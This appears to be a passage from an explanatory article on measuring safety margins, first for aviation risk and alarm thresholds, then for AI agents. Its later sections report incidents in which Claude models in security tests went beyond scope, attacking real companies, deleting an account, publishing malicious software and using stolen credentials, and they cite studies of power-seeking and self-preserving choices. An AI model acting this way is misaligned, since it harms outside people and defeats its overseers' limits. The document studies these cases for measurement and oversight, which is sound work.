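|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Failover relaxed | 2.39 | 1.49 | 2.4 |
| Braking relaxed as well | 24 | 15 | 24 |

The baseline was already 60% above its target before any relaxation. The true excess is larger, because the target for specific conditions uses up the whole allowance for all operations. If a tenth of operations have a risk of 1 in 100,000, they alone produce one overrun per million operations, so the other nine tenths would have to be free of risk. If the target were one per million in every condition, the baseline would be 16 times the target.

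Denney and Pai assume that the baseline meets the target, and their numbers are only illustrations, so no real aircraft is affected. But the same mistake could easily occur in a real safety case, where one team sets the target and another tracks the ratio. They define the risk ratio for an accident relative to the approved baseline, but for events in general they divide by the specific target. Reporting the ratios to both the baseline and the target would have exposed the problem and taken little extra work.

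Denney and Pai turn the specific target into a rule that allows at most one overrun in 100,000 operations. An airport at the baseline risk would meet that rule 52% of the time, so counting overruns would probably not have shown that the risk was above the target.

### Setting an alarm threshold

A rule like this is a safety performance indicator, which UL 4600 defines as a metric with a threshold that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. If the claim is that cars recognise closed lanes, the threshold might be 1 entry into a closed lane per 5,000 closures. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to respond. Ratiu and colleagues point out that staying below the threshold does not prove the claim, because the indicator may miss some of the ways the claim can fail.

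Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. It also strongly recommends that developers compare predictions from their leading indicators with the harm that followed, and recalibrate the indicators. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, asks for a similar continuous safety assessment of machine-learning systems, in which the developer sets targets and thresholds in advance and checks in-service data against them.

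To set a threshold, the developer needs the failure rate that the model predicts and a higher rate that would call for action. For the failover, these could be 25% and 40%. Denney and Pai's own indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 operations, which they derive from a reliability slightly better than the tests showed. Here is how that rule compares with others:

| Alarm rule | False alarm if 25% fail | Detection if 40% fail |
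|---|---|---|
| 3 or more failures in 10 | 47% | 83% |
| 5 or more in 10 | 8% | 37% |
| 17 or more in 50 | 10% | 84% |
| 34 or more in 100 | 3% | 91% |

The original rule would trigger an alarm almost half the time even if the barrier were exactly as reliable as in testing, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold to 5 fixes this but misses most real declines. Only observing more operations reduces both false alarms and missed declines. An airport with 10 such operations a month would need ten months to apply the last rule, and a barrier that had dropped to 60% reliability would fail about 15 extra times in that period.

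Tracking more indicators also produces more false alarms. Suppose a fleet tracks 100 kinds of event, each with a predicted count of 10 per quarter. An alarm set at 16 events detects a doubled rate 84% of the time but produces about five false alarms per quarter across the fleet. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces false alarms to about one every nine months, but detects a doubled rate only 53% of the time.

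A developer can ease this trade-off by using two thresholds. Crossing the lower one starts an investigation, which requires few resources, so frequent false alarms are tolerable. Crossing the higher one restricts the system immediately. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from lowering speeds to closing off certain areas and grounding the fleet. For severe events, the lower threshold should be a single case. If 0.1 injuries are predicted and the prediction is correct, the chance of a false alarm is about 10%, which is acceptable when the alarm only starts an investigation.

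Waymo's recall shows how much timing can matter. Six of the thirteen construction-zone entries in the notice had happened by April 19. An indicator that allowed two a month would have triggered an alert that day, a month before the other seven. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and the notice does not describe Waymo's own indicators.

Indicators can also be used to monitor for conditions that the model did not cover. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA applies the idea of an operational design domain to any AI-based system. Their method draws the domain's boundary from recorded data and sets the alarm by a stated budget for false exclusions, the share of normal conditions that the monitor may wrongly reject. With a budget of 1%, the monitor would raise about one false alarm in every 100 normal situations. A smaller budget would widen the boundary and let more unfamiliar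 conditions through.

No set of indicators will cover everything, so Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. The most useful of these checks is for losses that occurred without an earlier alarm from a lower-level indicator. If a car injures a road worker while the count of closure entries is within its limit, the developer learns that the limit was too loose or that the indicator was counting the wrong thing.

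## Measuring margins for AI agents that act through software

The limits on an AI agent that works through software include permissions, rules and capability thresholds. A permission might let the agent read one folder but not another, and a rule might forbid it to touch systems outside its assignment. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised to take further precautions. Some limits are numeric, so the excess can be calculated. For example, an agent that spends $620 against a cap of $500 is 24% over. Most permissions have no such number, and a count of violations would be zero both for an agent that never tried to open a forbidden folder and for one that came within a single command of opening it.

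### Rates per task, per action and per hour

Exposure is also harder to define. In September 2026, Anthropic published a timeline of a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The run was a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. A configuration error had left the network connected to the internet. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the practice target, the model found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company from action 1,816 until it lost access at about action 1,969, and the transcript ends at action 2,074.

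Suppose this was the only violation in 1,000 runs of the same length, each lasting 20 hours. The rate then depends on what the analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actions during the attack | 1 in 13,500 |
| Violations per hour of work | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actions that deleted a user's account | 1 in 2.1 million |

Counting violations per action instead of per task can also reverse a ranking of agents. If agent A needs 10 actions per task and breaks a rule once in 1% of tasks, it has 1 violation per 1,000 actions. If agent B needs 100 actions per task and breaks a rule once in 2% of tasks, it has 1 violation per 5,000 actions. B's violation rate is twice A's per task but only a fifth of A's per action. Someone who hands over whole tasks needs the per-task comparison.

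Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how violations cluster. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model) for getting around restrictions. If each completion is one action and violations are independent, a run of n actions contains at least one with probability:

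P(violation in the run) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action independently has a 0.01% chance of being a violation, 18% of 2,000-action runs would contain at least one. If violations instead came in unbroken stretches of 154 actions, as in the Opus 4.7 attack, the same rate per action would affect only about 1 run in 770.

### Incidents on real systems

Anthropic's September account covers four incidents, all of which followed from the same kind of configuration error. They involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, because four runs of the Opus 4.7 exercise attacked the same company. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, flagged 9.2 million for signs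 of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. Dividing the violating runs by each total gives:

| Transcripts in the denominator | Violating runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 security tests | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million in the wide search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is about 2,900 times the lowest. A more useful denominator would be the runs in which the model had a live connection and could not finish the task by permitted means. The flagged transcripts are a poor substitute, since a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the connection was live.

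A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, comes closer. The institute deliberately enabled internet access for a capture-the-flag challenge, so every run had the opportunity to go beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so, and affected real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%, and almost 5,000 times the rate of 1 in 23,500. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, and they can both be right because the lower one averages over many models and tests, while the AISI figure describes a single model on a single challenge with its usual security safeguards switched off.

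In October, Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a tool that fetches web pages. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. These categories and verbal severity ratings cannot be converted into rates without the number of tasks in which each type of case could have occurred.

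Comparable rates from other developers are hard to find. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI post. METR included only incidents that the documents described in enough detail. The totals therefore depend heavily on how much each company publishes, and ranking developers by them would penalise those that disclose more.

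### How far past the limit

The accounts are least exact about severity. In July, Anthropic wrote that the first three incidents were closer to operational failures. By September, it had studied the same transcripts for longer and called the models' behaviour misaligned. A yearly count would not have shown this revision because the number of incidents had not changed.

The September account grades three of the models on a colour scale from green to red, which Anthropic calls subjective. The grades mostly concern reasoning, such as whether a model ignored evidence that its surroundings were real. Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange, and Opus 4.7 received a green and two yellows. Like ratings of a driver's attentiveness, such grades are relevant to predicting future incidents but do not measure the damage from past ones.

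The text gives figures for the damage in several places. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in less than an hour, and it used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the attacked company's users, 433 by its own count, and deleted an account. These figures have no common unit, and it is not obvious which incident was worse.

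Most current metrics for permissions give a yes or no, sometimes with a category. A fuller record could follow the aircraft scores and separately list the highest level of access the agent used (reading, changing or deleting), the number of people or systems affected, and the number of actions beyond the limit. The Opus 4.7 run would be recorded as "deleting, 433 people, 154 actions".

One of Anthropic's experiments comes near to measuring depth. Its researchers restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript, with and without added signs that it had no authorisation, and sorted the results by what the model did to the real company:

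| Added to the transcript | Only read data | Did something more intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A banner forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A direct instruction that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

A yes-or-no score would show that the banner cut violations to a third, from 69% to 23%, but not that it cut the more intrusive ones to a tenth, down to 2%. The exact percentages are consistent with 48 restarts per condition, and if that is the number, the 2% is a single run.

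Restarts can also show that a log makes a model look safer than it is. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the target was real. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the safe stop in the log was not what the model would usually have done.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

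Anthropic also built simulated situations to see how often its models would repeat such behaviour. In a capture-the-flag scenario run 150 times, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a second scenario, the models could finish the task only by crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%. The two newer models had similar rates in the first scenario but clearly different rates in the second, so neither has a single violation rate. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to attempt the crossing, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

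To estimate risk in real use, an analyst must multiply these percentages by the frequency of such situations. If such situations arise in 1 task out of 100,000, a rate of 33% means 3.3 severe violations per million tasks. If they arise in 1 out of 1,000, it means 330. Anthropic says it does not know the frequency, and warns that the percentages are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models.

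A test that finds no unwanted behaviour can still miss rare cases, because a developer may try 1,000 queries before release while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability. The same query can produce different outputs, so the paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of its outputs that show the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. This gives a yes-or-no limit something like a margin, since it distinguishes queries that are close to producing the behaviour from those that are far from it.

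They then use extreme value theory, as traffic researchers do with near misses, to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their model is equivalent to:

−ln p(n) = C · n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth highest is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. A curve through those two points gives:

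| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest values in the sample. If the highest of the 1,000 had been 1 in 100,000, the last row would be about 1 in 3,000, 50 times lower. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

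Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen probability. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers every query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million independent queries has a 1 in a million chance of failure, the worst-query risk is negligible, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query fails, is 63%.

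The main test used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predicted worst-query risks were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in only 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

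The part of the study closest to agents tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different standing instructions. Estimates of the share of instructions that led it to do so were off by a factor of about ten on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently with real tools. Estimating an elicitation probability for a long task also requires a lot of run time. Repeating a ten-hour run 100 times takes 1,000 hours for a single query.

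The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users change their requests as they learn what works, and an agent with new tools encounters situations that no earlier query covered. The method can forecast the results of more of the same kind of use, so it is a reasonable check before a wider release of a model already in limited use.

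### Capability thresholds as limits

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, whether or not it has done any harm. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to test each new model. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

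This limit of 2 has a measurable margin, unlike a permission. At 1.97, the margin is 0.03, or 1.5% of the limit. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been equally true at 1.1, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR had received the private version along with a large amount of other unpublished data, for a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures that remain. Since October 2025, an index of the models' test scores has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from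 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

That interval is too wide to show whether the company is above or below the limit of 2. At the same relative precision, the whole interval would lie above 2 only if the estimate exceeded about 2.5, and below 2 only if the estimate fell under about 1.4. The margin also depends on whether the limit applies to all acceleration or only the part due to AI, which METR puts at perhaps 80%. Counting only that part reduces an overall factor of 1.9 to about 1.7 and triples the margin from 0.1 to 0.3.

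Surveying staff does not help much. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an employee survey. METR found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Within a week, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, and the policy allows either basis.

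Acting on a projection makes sense when the margin is small and shrinking. If the factor stood at 1.97 and rose by 0.05 a month, it would pass 2 in about 18 days, long before anyone could confirm the crossing from test scores. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports the direction of Anthropic's forecast. But "we expect to cross" cannot be proven wrong without a number and a date. A forecast of 2.5 by June 2027, for example, could be checked against the observed figure that month.

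The limit can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. Yes-or-no answers from before and after such a change cannot show whether the margin shrank or the limit moved. Publishing the estimated factor over time could show which happened.
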